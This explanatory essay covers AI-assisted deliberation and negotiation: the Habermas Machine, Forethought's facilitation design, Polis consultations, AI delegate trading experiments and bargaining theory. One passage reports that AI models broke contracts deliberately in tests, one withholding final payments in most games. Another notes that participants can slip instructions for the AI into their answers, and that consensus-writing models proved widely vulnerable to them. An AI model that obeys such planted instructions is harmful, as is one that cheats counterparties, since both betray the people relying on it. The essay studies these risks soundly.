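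The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator, who had some training and was promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The machine's lead is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who never got to revise their statements after hearing criticism. Its bigger advantage is speed, as it took seconds while the humans took several minutes.

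The groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, and it grew by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, so something about the mediation made a difference. It may not have been the AI, because opinions seemed to converge just as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. In 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed.

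The same team then repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Their groups converged by a similar amount. Opinion across the whole sample showed some sign of a common shift on five of the nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

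More independent evidence comes from Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue in small groups before giving their opinions. The AI manages the conversation but does not draft statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues in which participants rated these discussions as highly as ones run by humans. But nobody in the experiments had anything to lose if the voting age changed, and the paper lists as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when something political is at stake.

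### Forethought's design for 3 to 300 people

Forethought's sketch of fast facilitation extends the Habermas Machine to suit working groups. Suppose 40 representatives of AI companies must decide how long to wait before using a new model to train its successor. The system would first read the background documents, then interview each representative briefly and in private, at a time that suits them. It would use the interviews to map the considerations on each side and the points of disagreement, and it would look up facts where they would help.

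It would then work out whose knowledge is most likely to affect the decision. Perhaps two of the 40 know how long the safety tests really take, and it would go back to them before asking anyone else. It would then circulate a summary, propose a decision or a next step, and revise the proposal in response to objections, for as many rounds as the decision deserved. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible with present technology, though it is unsure whether current models can keep an accurate map of an ongoing argument. It suggests starting with software that only prepares meeting agendas, partly because people may be uneasy about handing decisions to an AI.

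One of the two difficulties Forethought names is that the system has to be quicker and more pleasant than simpler methods. Five colleagues choosing an office can talk for ten minutes, and a club can hold a show of hands. The published tests of the Habermas Machine compare it with human mediators and with reading other people's opinions, so they don't show whether it beats a well-run meeting or a short poll. The case for AI is stronger with 40 busy people in different time zones, because it can interview them all at once.

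Even then, everyone has to read drafts and respond. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the limit, because AI has made mediation faster without reducing the work for participants. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves time but removes the step in which people change their minds, and the group may end up with an agreement that none of its members has thought about.

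The other difficulty is that participants may lie to the system or slip instructions for the AI into their answers. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, found that off-the-shelf models writing consensus statements are widely vulnerable to such instructions, and that combining defences substantially reduces this vulnerability.

Lying is harder to filter out, because an insincere opinion looks like any other. A voting rule that uses rankings instead of ratings can prevent one kind of lying, exaggeration. Suppose five members rate two drafts out of 7. Four of them give the first draft 6 and the second 5, and the fifth honestly gives them 4 and 5. The first draft wins by 28 points to 25. If the fifth member exaggerates and gives them 1 and 7, the second draft wins by 27 to 25. If the members rank the drafts instead, the fifth can't exaggerate the difference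 between them, and the first draft wins by four votes to one.

But in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule for choosing a winner from voters' rankings, if it has at least three possible winners and no element of chance, either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. The Habermas Machine can also be manipulated through what participants write, because it infers their rankings from the text. After the criticism stage, its statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, so a participant who noticed this would have a reason to complain even if they were satisfied.

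Forethought does not think abuse is a fundamental obstacle. It suggests that keeping the process transparent may be enough, because members could then search the record for foul play. This is hard to reconcile with private interviews, which are meant to let people admit things they would not say in front of the others. For confidential claims, Forethought suggests services that could confirm a fact without revealing it. A company could use such a service to prove that its safety tests take 90 days, but the service could not catch a company that pretended to dislike a 60-day wait, because there is no fact to check.

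### What happened when governments tried it

Taiwan has the best-known success. According to Blair and colleagues, Polis informed the country's national policy on ride-sharing services such as Uber.

In early 2025, Warren County in Kentucky asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see over the next 25 years. Its main city, Bowling Green, is expected to grow greatly in that time. Nearly 8,000 residents posted about 4,000 ideas on Polis and cast more than a million votes. Google's Sensemaker, an AI tool for summarising large discussions, sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* estimates that this saved 28 days of work.

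Around 100 local volunteers then spent months combining the residents' ideas with their own. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which went to the county's governing body on 30 April, recommends nine initiatives, including a developed riverfront, a larger convention centre and universal childcare. The county had not yet enacted them. Because the volunteers added their own ideas, it is hard to tell which of the nine would have been missing without the million votes. Participation was also voluntary, so the result reflects the people who cared enough to log on.

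A national version called We the People dealt with that last problem by choosing its participants at random. PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide* reports that the project recruited about 2,500 Americans, five from every congressional district, to discuss the country's future on the same platform. PBS describes it as a focus group, so it has no power to decide anything.

Other governments have used AI for narrower jobs. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) describes a consultation in Cambridge, England, where an AI tool halved the time officials needed to analyse written responses. It also reports that more than 18,000 people joined a Polis discussion run by Finland's innovation agency in 2024. The most common uses among its 50 cases were summarising, translating and answering questions. These uses make listening to people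 less work, but they don't in themselves help people agree, and the brief doesn't report any decision that changed because of the Cambridge consultation or the Finnish discussion.

The London borough of Camden and the think tank Demos are running a trial that alternates between a large group and a small one. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* explains that over 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they needed social care. Then 41 of them, picked at random to reflect the borough, discussed the subject in three online sessions. The plan was to take their ideas back to the wider public, then to the small group again. The trial was still at the third of these four stages when Demos described it, so there was no council decision to judge it by.

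AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Anthropic later took one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, and added it to the rules it used in training Claude 3. The change was small, and it was easy to make because Anthropic had helped run the consultation and also decided what the rules would be.

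### Bland statements and missing minorities

The easiest way to win everyone's approval is to leave out anything that somebody might dislike. The statement "Our roads should be safe" would score very well on Polis but wouldn't help anyone plan a road. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that a Habermas Machine for large groups might produce short, bland statements if its developers trained it only to win endorsement. This did not happen in groups of five, and the outside judges rated the machine's statements as more informative than the human ones. But 1,000 people may not be able to find something specific to agree on, as five people usually can.

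One proposal for large groups is to work in layers. The system would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, write a statement for each table, merge the statements ten at a time, and then merge the ten results. People could check each merged statement against the ten it came from, which they cannot do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. The method is untested, and it could lose minority views. A view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter at each table, so a system that tended to drop lone views could leave it out of all 100 statements before the first merge.

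The Habermas Machine represented minority opinions well in small groups. Where opinion was split, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to measure how far each statement leaned towards either side, and found that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29% and the revised ones 36%. This measure doesn't show whether the minority's best argument survived, because a statement can be evenly balanced between the two sides without mentioning why anyone disagreed.

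Gudiño-Rosero built AI versions of Swiss members of parliament from their records and had those from the same party deliberate. The resulting statements covered more of the party's range of views than its press releases did, though mainly for parties on the left and in the centre. But he warns that combining everyone's concerns into a single statement can hide disputes that voters need to see. He recommends that such a system state the party's position and then list the points on which its members disagree.

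This is good advice for facilitation in general, and it also helps avoid bland statements. A council learns much more from "we agree on the data centre's size and disagree about who pays for the power lines" than from a paragraph that everyone can sign. Polis similarly reports divisive statements along with popular ones. According to a speaker in a Taiwanese transcript on SayIt, Polis's designers also made sure that a group of five stays visible on the map next to a group of tens of thousands.

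### Who writes the prompt

An organiser who wants the data centre built could ask the AI to find conditions under which residents would accept it. An opponent could ask for the town's main concerns about it. Both might get an accurate summary of the same opinions, but the two summaries would push the council in opposite directions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics of the Habermas Machine who make related points. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's training data, its target and its way of combining opinions all contain hidden judgements about what deliberation is for. Volpe objects to the target itself, and points out that Habermas never said discussion should be steered towards consensus.

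Tessler and colleagues tested for one kind of steering by checking whether groups that saw more statements leaning one way then moved that way. They found no significant link, which is reassuring about accidental bias in the model, although a test on 200 people could miss a small effect. The test did not cover deliberate steering, because the researchers had no stake in the answers. They had also screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive replies. This is sensible in an experiment, but critics worry about the same power to screen questions.

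A divided group can protect itself with fairly little effort. Its members can agree on the question and the prompt before anyone gives an opinion, and each side can later run the same opinions through a model of its own choice to see whether the summary differs. Tessler and colleagues also propose showing participants how the system predicted their rankings, so that they can correct it. This matters most for people who write in dialect or in a second language, since language models may predict their preferences less accurately. Members of a group of 40 might well check the predictions made about them, but in a group of 8,000 residents most would never do so.

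### Agreement in words

Gudiño-Rosero cites peace dialogues between Israelis and Palestinians that reached some of the highest levels of agreement. AI cut the process from months to hours, and between 84% and 96% of participants agreed with statements such as one calling for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages. The participants had no power to carry out either measure.

The same gap exists in ordinary local government. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* says that consultations often have little connection with the decisions they are meant to inform, and attributes this partly to a lack of political will. Better summaries will not fix that, but it can help to settle in advance who must do what with the result. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the recommendations of a randomly selected citizens' assembly went to a direct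 public vote, which a report from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences calls a first in American history. The vote gave the assembly its influence, and a town could just as easily hold one on the results of a Polis discussion.

Trust may also suffer when people agree through a machine. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues accept that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail if the people who have to carry it out do not trust each other. In Camden, Demos found that people needed to see each other on video at the start to form relationships, and several wanted the cameras on throughout, although video takes up time that the software was meant to save.

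A facilitated discussion between Alder and Birch would most likely produce a statement that each would slow down if the other did. That would still leave open what Birch gets for giving up its chance to catch up. Any concession to one company on that point leaves the other worse off, so no wording will be equally welcome to both.

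## Negotiation by AI delegates

Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed in principle to slow down together, but must still settle what Birch gets for giving up its chance to catch up. Birch wants computing time, Alder wants a long pause, and each hides how much it would concede. Human negotiators might need months to reach a deal. Forethought proposes giving most of the work to AI delegates and a neutral mediator, while Alder and Birch keep the final decision.

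### From interview to signature

A delegate starts with preference elicitation, which means finding out what a person wants, through questions or records, in enough detail to act for them. Birch's delegate might ask the chief executive whether a shorter pause matters more than extra computing time. It would ask more questions whenever the talks reached an important point that the interview had not covered.

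In a simple case for the mediator, the companies already have a draft deal with a 60-day pause, and they are considering two changes. The numbers show how much each company would gain or lose:

| Change to the draft | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the pause to 90 days | +5 | −2 |
| Give Birch more computing time | −3 | +6 |
| Both changes together | +2 | +4 |

Without something in return, Birch would refuse the longer pause and Alder would refuse to hand over more computing time. A mediator that has seen both companies' figures can propose the two changes as a package without showing either company the other's figures. People can find such a package when there are two issues, but 20 yes-or-no issues allow more than a million packages, which only software can search easily.

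Even a good proposal reveals some information, because Birch can infer that Alder probably gains from it. A mediator that made hundreds of proposals would gradually expose both lists, so it should make few. Once it finds a promising package, the delegates take it to the two chief executives, who approve or reject it.

Field trials suggest that the weak part of AI delegation is finding out what people want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Delegates then traded for them without checking back. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that one more question before the deal closed would have prevented.

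A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much a delegate learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and their delegates' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a short conversation, but random guessing would agree on 50%. The delegates traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the delegates had too little information about the people they represented.

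### Krier's market for side effects

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* sets out the most ambitious plan for AI delegates. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having a delegate that knows them well, with these delegates constantly bargaining over the ways people affect each other, such as noise, fumes and ugly buildings. Governments now handle most of these conflicts with general rules, because transaction costs are too high for private deals.

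In one of his examples, a diesel delivery truck is about to drive past the home of a child with asthma. The family's delegate asks a high fee to enter the street, and the neighbours' delegates add theirs. The truck's delegate compares the total with the cost of another route. If the detour costs $4 and the fees come to $3, the truck pays and drives through, but if they come to $6, it takes the detour. Unlike a ban on traffic, which would treat these trips alike, the delegates give a neighbour in labour a clear road to the hospital for free, because their principals would want that.

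Nobody could approve thousands of such deals a day, so Krier's delegates would have to act on what they already know about people. His proposal relies on delegates knowing people far better than a five-minute interview allows. He expects them to learn from many conversations over a long time.

His other main example is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. The developer's delegate has to find a price that every homeowner would accept. If the developer is willing to pay it, the building goes up and the residents get compensation. Otherwise the neighbourhood stays as it is.

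An owner could hold out for an absurd sum because nothing can happen without their consent. Krier suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. As safeguards, he suggests that owners who habitually name huge prices lose voting weight or pay a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, and that any group that blocks a project compensate the people who would have benefited from it.

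Krier expects good delegates to become as widely affordable as good phones. Until then, he proposes that governments or charities give poorer people vouchers for delegates or a basic allowance of computing power. Even with a delegate, a family short of cash may accept $2 to put up with fumes that a rich family would not tolerate for $200. Krier accepts that money distorts bargaining in this way, and would settle matters such as a neighbourhood's character by equal votes. Somebody would still have to decide which disputes to settle by bargaining and which by vote.

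The bargaining also needs an initial assignment of rights. The truck's operator must pay to enter if the family has a right to clean air, but if the operator has a right to the road, the family must pay to keep the truck away and may not be able to afford it. Krier calls assigning these rights a constitutional choice that delegates cannot make. He would start from existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics, enforcement to the courts, and the prevention of catastrophic risks to the state.

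### The cost of private information

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit that applies to every negotiator, human or artificial. They considered a seller who owns one item and a buyer who may want it, each of whom knows only their own value for it. Following the statement in *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015), no procedure can have all of these properties at once:

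- Each side does best by being honest if the other side is honest.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- The buyer's payment covers what the seller receives, with no money from outside.
- Neither side, whatever its value, expects to lose by taking part.

The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that their possible ranges overlap, so the parties cannot be sure a worthwhile deal exists. If everyone knew that Birch would accept less than $3 billion and that Alder would pay more, the two could settle on $3 billion without revealing anything else.

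The standard example shows how much the parties lose. The buyer's value and the seller's value can each be anything between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Let *d* be the buyer's value minus the seller's, which is what the two would gain by trading. Small gains are more common than large ones, and the density of *d* is 1 − *d*. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be:

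∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6, or about 0.167

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the gain is at least 1/4. The average gain is then:

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64, or about 0.141

This is about 84% of the possible gain, and a simple sealed-bid procedure can achieve it. Each side submits a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of their value plus 1/12, and the seller asks for two thirds of theirs plus 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 therefore offers 0.62, while a seller with a value of 0.6 asks for 0.65. They do not trade, although a price of 0.7 would suit both.

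The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable. The 16% includes only gains the buyer and seller would have made. A loss of that size seems tolerable for furniture, but a pause that is barely worthwhile for Alder and Birch might matter enormously to everyone else, and private information tends to prevent exactly this kind of deal.

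According to *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023), the result is that efficient trade is impossible unless an outsider covers some of the losses. A government could do this by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value, so that neither would have a reason to lie about its own value. In the standard example, the subsidy would average 1/6, which equals the parties' average combined gain from trading. That is poor value for most goods, but it could be cheap for a pause that protected millions of people.

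### Why large groups do worse

Krier's homeowners face a harder version of the problem because every one of them must agree. Rafael Rob studied this situation in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Private Information* (1989). George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a more general result in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990): the chance of a deal falls towards zero as the group grows, even if it becomes almost certain that the deal is worthwhile. This holds when people's valuations are private and independent, everyone can refuse, no outside money is available, and the project does not produce enough to pay everyone the most that anyone might plausibly need.

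For example, suppose a new building would cost each homeowner between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and the developer would gain $75,000 per home. The average loss is $50,000, so on a street with many homes, the developer's gain would almost certainly exceed the homeowners' total loss.

| Homes | Chance that the building is worth more than the damage | Highest achievable chance of a deal |
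|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 21% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 7% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

An owner on a long street can exaggerate their loss with little risk, because one claim among 50 seldom decides whether the project goes ahead. To make honesty at least as profitable as exaggeration, the developer has to pay owners, with these numbers, an average of twice what they lose. A developer with $75,000 per home can therefore afford to build only when losses average $37,500 or less, which almost never happens on a long street. If the building were worth more than $100,000 per home, the developer could offer everyone $100,000 and always succeed.

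Krier says honesty is the best move in his bargaining club. He argues that overstating your minimum might make the deal fail and would not raise your payment, because everyone receives the same clearing price. Whether this is right depends on how the software sets that price. Suppose three owners would accept $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, and the developer would pay each of them up to $75,000. A common price that all three accept has to be at least $60,000. If the software sets the price at the highest minimum entered, the third owner can gain $10,000 by entering $70,000 instead of $60,000.

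The software could instead fix the price before anyone answers. Owners would then do best to answer honestly, as Krier says, because none of them could change the price. But every owner would still have to accept it, and at $75,000 each, ten owners would all agree only 5.6% of the time. The club cannot both keep its members honest and respond to their needs well enough to make deals likely on a long street.

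Krier's fees and compensation rules could still help, because they drop the assumption that people can refuse for free. An owner who really would lose $90,000 would have to pay to say so or to block the project. A town might reasonably prefer this to never building anything, but some residents would end up worse off without having agreed to it. The same problem arises with the shared payments in *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023), which presents large groups as a possible way around the two-person theorem. If every home gets $60,000, the owner who loses $90,000 is still $30,000 worse off.

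The result is less discouraging for AI developers, because six companies are nearer the top of the table than the bottom, and the gains from avoiding a disaster may be large enough to compensate all of them generously.

### Which costs AI can remove

Without software, contacting 50 households about one truck's fumes would cost far more than the harm the fumes cause. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower search, communication and contracting costs dramatically. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that sellers deliberately make hard to compare. One reader of Krier's essay pointed to job applications, where AI lets people send huge numbers of tailored CVs, which makes it harder for employers to find the right candidate. The effort of applying used to show that a candidate was interested.

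Faster bargaining does not give anyone a better reason to be honest. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traced financial markets from trading floors to AI agents and concluded: "Impossibility results persist; only their cost moves." In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest AI agents left some gains from trade unrealised, and the paper cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as context.

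AI can get round the theorem when it makes private information public. An auditor can confirm how long Birch's safety tests take, but not how much Birch dislikes a pause. Alder's delegate might infer that dislike from Birch's past behaviour. This would make a deal more likely, but it would also let Alder offer the least that Birch would accept.

Real negotiators fall well short of what theory allows, so AI still has plenty of room to help. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares AI agents in supply-chain bargaining with the theoretical equilibrium to find where an agent loses money for the firm it represents. The agent might give away too much to the other side, delay a deal until it is worth less, or accept terms that are worse than no deal. Better training can fix all three problems.

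### Experiments with people and delegates

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI in the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody, while each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. The players take turns proposing trades, nine in all, and keep whatever they gain.

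In the study, 216 people played the game, and AI players then played it from the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and language models up to 62%. A program written for the game did better than either, achieving 74–80% across the versions. It proposed self-interested trades, which the other players often rejected. People preferred trades that looked fair, while the language models made generous offers that other models usually accepted. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best AI negotiators of late 2026.

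Some of the same researchers then studied how people would use AI help in this game (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Choose Your Agent*). They put 243 people into groups of three, and each of the 81 groups played three games with a different kind of help in each. An adviser recommended a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player without asking. All three used the same model, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

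When participants were asked which they would want next time, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Yet only access to delegates noticeably raised the groups' gains. Groups without AI in the earlier research achieved 53.7% of the possible gains, and access to delegates added an estimated 8.4 percentage points. Advisers added 0.6 points and coaches 2.6, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

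The delegate result is weaker than it first looks. If delegates made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 3% of the time. Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of help, which made a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raised the figure to 10%. The estimate would also put these groups at about 62%, above the 59.5% the same AI achieved in simulations where it played every seat, even though many players used the delegate rarely or never.

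The researchers' explanation is that people filter out good advice. Accepted trades from AI proposals created more value than trades people devised alone, but players with an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious swaps. Time pressure probably made this worse. The AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving players less time to consider its advice, while a delegate could simply move. The delegates did not seem to exploit anyone, since players who moved for themselves also did better in games with delegates.

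People may accept better advice if they can more easily see why it is good. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people negotiate a flat rental with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues. The tenants did about equally well with up to three issues, but much worse with more. The researchers then gave them a display that estimated which terms the landlord would probably accept. This prevented most of the decline and left every decision to the tenant. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a similar display might help Birch's chief executive follow complex talks without handing them over.

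Players in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues could not see who was using AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) suggests that hiding it may have mattered. In that study, 2,234 people played in groups of three for ten rounds. Each round, a group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but everyone was human.

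In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled as human. They were left out of deals slightly more often, which accounted for 29% of the gap, and the rest came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. People made every decision, so the label itself caused the loss.

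Some groups were told that the AI players were acting for humans. The penalty in those groups was £0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 in groups told that the AI acted for itself. These results don't clearly show that acting for a human reduces the penalty, though a small reduction is possible. Someone who openly sends an AI delegate may therefore lose more from its being labelled as AI than they gain from its skill, but neither experiment measured both effects together. If both sides send delegates, the penalty might disappear during the talks and return when a human has to approve the result.

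### Markets full of delegates

Krier's plan needs very large numbers of delegates to deal with each other. In an experiment by Imas and Krishnan, each AI agent started with one good and wanted a different one, so it had to find another agent that had the good it wanted and wanted the good it had. Barter worked with only a few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half got what they wanted.

The researchers then tried other arrangements. A central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents write IOUs also didn't help much, and the agents never started using the IOUs as money. When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted, although the two researchers assumed that the exchange would run smoothly.

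AI developers could run into the same problem. Alder may want Birch's safety data while Birch wants computing time that only a third company can spare. A mediator for several companies would help by giving them a common unit of account, so that Birch could earn credit from Alder and spend it on the third company's computing time.

Newer models still have this difficulty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs. They struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals, as delegates in a negotiation must. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge even if nobody plans it, and discuss ways to design one deliberately, including auctions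 that would allocate resources fairly.

The market in Project Deal worked. Delegates for 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for things such as a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and received $100 each to spend, so the market was much friendlier than most.

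### Do stronger models win better terms?

Anthropic also ran three other copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four copies, every delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. It also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, with the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did. Bargaining instructions mattered much less. Telling a delegate to haggle hard had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each market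 dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a split that could easily be chance.

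This is a problem for Krier's plan, which relies on competition to keep delegates good and on people to identify and abandon those that serve them badly. A seller who gets $38 for a bike doesn't know that another delegate would have got $65. People could learn this from published tests that run the same market with different models, as Anthropic did. Vouchers would also need to account for quality, since a free but weaker delegate could cost a poor family money on every deal.

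The effect could be much larger between AI developers, because the leading company probably also has the best AI negotiator. If Alder leads, Birch has good reason to insist on a mediator that Alder did not build and to have its own experts examine any package before it signs, because Birch can refuse a bad deal only if it can tell that the deal is bad.

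## Contracts, escrow and arbitration that make promises binding

Suppose the negotiations produce a deal in which Alder gives Birch computing time now and Birch then pauses for 90 days. Both companies prefer this to no deal. But once Birch has used the computing time, it gains nothing more by pausing and may fall behind its competitors. Alder can foresee this, so it may refuse to sign a deal it likes.

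AI agents have good reason for such caution with each other. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers under 11-week catering contracts, with no penalty for breaking them. Each model dealt with a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. As suppliers, the three models broke it in 16–42% of games, compared with 3% for a program designed to comply. The models were no more reliable when contracts were easier to fulfil, and an analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of their breaches as customers as deliberate.

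The researchers had told the models only to maximise their own gains. Breaches became much rarer when they told the models not to cheat first, or that the parties would deal with each other again. But the models also earned less, because much of their advantage had come from cheating. A company that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to omit such instructions, so its partners need protection that does not depend on what it tells its agent.

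### Pledges that wait for other pledges

Sometimes people hold back only because they fear that nobody else will contribute. An assurance contract removes this risk by making each pledge binding only if enough other people pledge too. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only when a project reaches its target.

Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 100 from a flood barrier that costs 600. An organiser asks each of them for 70 and will build only if all ten sign. If they all do, each gains 30. But anyone who expects a neighbour to refuse gains nothing by signing, so all ten may stay at home. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed a remedy, which is to pay a bonus to those who sign if the contract fails. With a bonus of 5, each neighbour faces these payoffs:

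| What the other nine do | Sign | Don't sign |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | 100 − 70 = 30 | 0 |
| Eight or fewer sign | 5 | 0 |

Signing is now better whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok calls the contract "dominant". If all ten therefore sign, the organiser collects 700, builds the barrier, pays no bonuses and keeps 100. If one neighbour refuses, the organiser owes the other nine a total of 45. The possible profit of 100 is its reward for taking that risk.

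Now suppose the organiser needs only eight signatures. Eight payments of 70 would leave it 40 short, so it raises the price to 75:

| What the other nine do | Sign | Don't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or nine sign | 25 | 100 |
| Exactly seven sign | 25 | 0 |
| Six or fewer sign | 5 | 0 |

Now someone who expects eight others to sign does better by staying out, since they get the barrier for free. The barrier can still go up, because if exactly eight people sign, any withdrawal would stop it. But the contract doesn't specify which two people get the free ride. If the neighbours can't agree on that and each signs with the same probability, that probability is about 65% in equilibrium, and eight or more sign only a quarter of the time.

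Requiring every signature prevents free riding but gives everyone a veto. A neighbour who values the barrier at 60 will not pay 70 for it, so one such person can stop the project. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts will seldom raise large sums, because it is hard to find many people who all value something above a known minimum. They do help on a small scale. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which the contracts increased the provision of shared goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that the bonuses also worked in later laboratory tests.

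Six AI developers could use the same idea by signing an agreement to pause that takes effect only when all six have signed. None would have to fear pausing alone, and with the stag hunt payoffs that may be enough. If the agreement needed only five signatures, the sixth company could keep racing while the others paused. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, even six signatures would not be enough, because each company would still gain by breaking the pause after it began. The neighbours can pay when they sign, but developers can only keep their promise over the 90 days that follow.

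### Programs that read each other's code

Alder could make its promise more believable by letting a program decide for it and showing Birch the code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the Alder and Birch game, both could submit this one:

```
if the other program is identical to this one: be careful
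otherwise: race
```

If both do so, the texts match, both programs choose care, and each company gets 3 under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If Birch submits anything else, hoping to race while Alder is careful, the texts differ and Alder's program races, so Birch gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The companies cooperate without a court, even though they play only once and can't punish each other later.

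Tennenholtz proved that similar programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes in any game, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1. But two programs that always race are also in equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely.

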